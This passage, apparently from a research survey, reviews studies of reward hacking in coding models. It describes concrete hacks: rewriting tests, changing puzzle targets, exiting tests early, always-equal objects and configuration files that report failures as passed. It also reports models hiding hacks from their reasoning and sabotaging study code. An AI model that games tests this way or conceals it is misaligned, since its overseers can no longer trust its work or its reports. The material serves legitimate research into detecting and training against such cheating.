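Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the result. According to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, Datacurve sells coding data to AI laboratories and used the finding to promote its own benchmark. Mentat adds that Datacurve later had to withdraw some scores on that benchmark because its testers had leaked an answer to a model in the same way. Datacurve did publish the benchmark and the record of every run, so others can check its count.

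### A few examples of cheating

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested more directly whether a loophole is enough to make a model cheat. They turned the Countdown number puzzle into a small programming task with two files. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other holds the test. A model can edit both files and is rewarded if the test passes, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test to always pass. The researchers separately checked answers against the original puzzle, so they knew which successes were genuine.

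Of eight instruction-tuned models trained on these puzzles with GRPO, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles without using the loophole, even though it was plainly visible and using it earned full reward.

The team then took models that had stayed honest, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Following common practice, they had kept every solution that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) passed by cheating, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it could not solve a puzzle. The models still almost never cheated after fine-tuning. But during reinforcement learning, the share of cheating rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and genuine solutions became rarer as the models abandoned a method that worked.

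When Khalifa and colleagues removed the 190 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Both runs used the same model, loophole, reward and algorithm. This is the best evidence that earlier training can determine whether a model exploits a loophole.

Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat from the examples, and Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time. But when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a smaller set of 2,000 solutions, of which only 100 (5%) were examples of cheating, it ended up cheating about 80% of the time. For this small model, the share of cheating examples in the data seems to have mattered more than their number.

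The models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's examples, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular method as well as a willingness to cheat. That is plausible, because o4-mini's examples included rewritten tests. But the two models also differ in size, and the larger one never cheated without examples, so we don't know which method it would have found on its own.

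### Knowing the same tricks

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) varied how models learned about the available hacks. They trained four models from three families (two Qwen2.5-Coder models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B) on hard competitive programming problems. The program that ran the tests had three known weaknesses. A submission could stop the tests early and report success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or include a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed.

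In one set of runs, the instructions described all three hacks. Every model learned to cheat, mostly by stopping the tests early. This is what the common-loophole explanation predicts, since that hack takes one line of code. In another set, the instructions didn't mention hacking, but the models had earlier trained on invented documents about the test program. All four again learned to cheat. Gemma, Llama and the smaller Qwen model mostly stopped the tests early, though the Qwen model started doing so later and did it less often. The larger Qwen model most often used the configuration file.

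The reward can't explain which hack a model learns, because either hack passes the tests. The model's earlier training might explain it, or one hack may have succeeded a few times early on and then taken over, as one style of answer did in *Echo Chamber*. Repeating the training from the same starting model would distinguish these two explanations.

Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating in *Countdown-Code* but cheated in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so its resistance was not a fixed trait. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues chose problems so hard that almost no submission was a genuine solution in the runs where the instructions included the hacks. Cheating was nearly the only way to earn the reward for passing in those runs.

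Knowing how to cheat isn't enough to make a model do it either, at least in finished models. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten submissions written by the cheating models they had trained. They presented the submissions as a teammate's work and asked for code to solve a new problem. The table shows how often five of the models given these submissions copied each hack.

| Model | Configuration file | Stopping the tests early |
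|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |

Hu and colleagues point out that the configuration file resembles ordinary test equipment, whereas a command to quit has no obvious place in a solution. Some models may therefore have copied the file without recognising what it did. The count also favours models that program well, because it includes a submission only if the program fails a stricter test. It leaves out cases where a model copied the file and also solved the problem.

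As in Datacurve's audit, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated often and GPT-5.5 hardly ever, but Gemini's rate went from about 1% to over 70%, so a model that ignores one exploit may readily use another. Even GPT-5.5 cheated more readily in some conditions. After seeing ten examples of the configuration file, it used a hack on 25% of the problems it had first failed when Hu and colleagues gave it the test results and let it try again.

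### Training in flawed environments

Models could acquire the same hacks by practising on the same flawed tasks. This is plausible for open models, because developers reuse public collections of coding tasks and recorded solutions. Rajan examined 873 recorded solutions that had passed their tests, from a collection used to train an open coding model. A Claude model compared each solution's behaviour with that of the correct fix and judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong. The figure was 5.4% in a second collection. One wrong solution detected the random numbers that the test would use and returned answers from a prepared table.

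Both figures are well above the 1.2% that changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's behaviour, but they measure something different. Many of the wrong solutions were probably honest mistakes that weak tests failed to catch, and imitating a mistake doesn't teach a model to cheat. Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training.

The explanation is hard to test for the closed models in Gray Swan's table because the large laboratories do not publish their training environments. Some laboratories buy coding data from outside companies such as Datacurve, but this does not show that two of them bought the same flawed tasks.

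According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, in August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst such environments they could find and called it Hacker Opus. It then cheated in many other tests. On requests that had nothing to do with hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary Opus. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet. But it would do such things if the prompt said that its response would be graded and it could see a grader.

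So the cheating spread widely among graded tasks but hardly at all to other requests, unless someone made them look like graded tasks. If other models generalise in the same way, models from two laboratories could cheat on the same new benchmark without having trained in any of the same environments. Each model could have learned from its own laboratory's flawed tasks that a visible grader is worth attacking.

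An Anthropic study from November 2025 found that cheating generalised more widely. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about hacks and trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, but it also began to consider harmful goals and hide them, and it tried to sabotage code for the study itself. The cheating generalised much less when researchers told the model during training that hacking was allowed. How far cheating generalises may therefore depend on whether a model has learned to treat it as a violation, though the two models differed in other ways too.

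*Countdown-Code* gives a smaller example of models cheating on new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of their trained models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and showed them only some of the tests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of cheating solutions among those that passed the visible tests rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. Here the models wrote the expected answers into their programs instead of rewriting the test. The researchers infer that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. That may be right, but their automatic monitor checked only for copied or fixed answers, so it could not have found many other kinds of cheating.

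### What developers do about it

Developers can also train a model not to cheat. According to NIST, developers say they try to detect and prevent reward hacking during training and to reduce it in released models. This could explain why Claude Opus 5 copied the configuration file far less often than Opus 4.7. But a newer model also has different training data and is usually more capable, and nobody outside the company can tell which change mattered.

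Capability is a serious alternative explanation because models cheat more when honest work is hard. A strong model may score well on Gray Swan's test partly because it seldom needs to cheat. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark, removes that advantage by including incorrect tests that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is evidence of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues report that leading models cheated on up to 76% of its more realistic tasks. Running such a test on the current models would show whether those at the top of Gray Swan's table are more honest or just better at the work.

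Controlled experiments show that penalizing cheating during training can reduce it, including on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for detected cheating by 25%, 50% or 75%. All three penalties brought cheating in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct below 20%, while honest solutions kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, which was not used in training, from 38% to 15%.

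It may seem odd that a model stops cheating when cheating still earns three-quarters of the reward. Under GRPO, though, a hack that earns 0.75 loses ground whenever enough of the other answers are honest successes that earn 1. On a problem the model can't solve, the penalty does nothing. Suppose that one answer in eight cheats and earns a reduced reward $r$, while the other seven fail and earn nothing. The mean is $r/8$ and the standard deviation is $r\sqrt{7}/8$, so the hack's advantage is

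$$\frac{r - r/8}{r\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65,$$

whatever the size of $r$. A partial penalty therefore works only where honest success is already fairly common. A developer who wants to discourage cheating on the hardest tasks has to cut its reward to zero, as Xiaomi did, or push it below the reward for failure.

Telling a model not to cheat is less dependable. In *Countdown-Code*, a strict prohibition during training stopped most of the cheating, but genuine solutions fell to zero. Hu and colleagues found that a prohibition delayed and reduced cheating without preventing it. Their models often left the hack out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate, though one of them correctly identified the same hacks as cheating when asked about them in general terms. Similarly, METR found that finished models disavowed cheating when asked about it but did it anyway. So knowing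 the rules is probably not enough to keep a model's rate of cheating low.

### Do hacks spread the way checking does?

The experiments on cheating closely resemble those on reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama some examples of checking and backtracking, and reinforcement learning then strengthened those habits. Khalifa and colleagues gave Qwen some examples of cheating on a version of the same puzzle, and reinforcement learning strengthened the cheating. In both cases the model picked up a behaviour from earlier data, which the reward then selected.

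Checking an answer takes more skill than cheating. It helps only if the model can recognise a mistake, whereas even a weak model can pass a test by rewriting it. On hard tasks, cheating should therefore give a larger and more uniform advantage across models than checking does. If developers left both behaviours alone, one might expect models to be more alike in how they cheat than in how they reason. But developers try to remove cheating and keep checking, and they differ in how hard they try and how well they succeed. Those differences would produce a spread like the one in Gray Swan's table even if all the models had much the same underlying tendency to cheat.

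Supply and selection don't yet predict which models will cheat. Two Qwen models learned to cheat in *Countdown-Code* without any examples. Their pretraining may have supplied the idea, but that explains the result only after the fact. Starting rates are little help in predicting cheating, because even the models that later cheated most began near zero. The difference between cheating in one sample in a thousand and one in a million could decide the outcome of a short run, as with rare reasoning habits, but an ordinary test before training would miss it. Sampling each model many thousands of times before training, and counting the rare attempts to change the target or the test, would show whether supply can be measured in advance.
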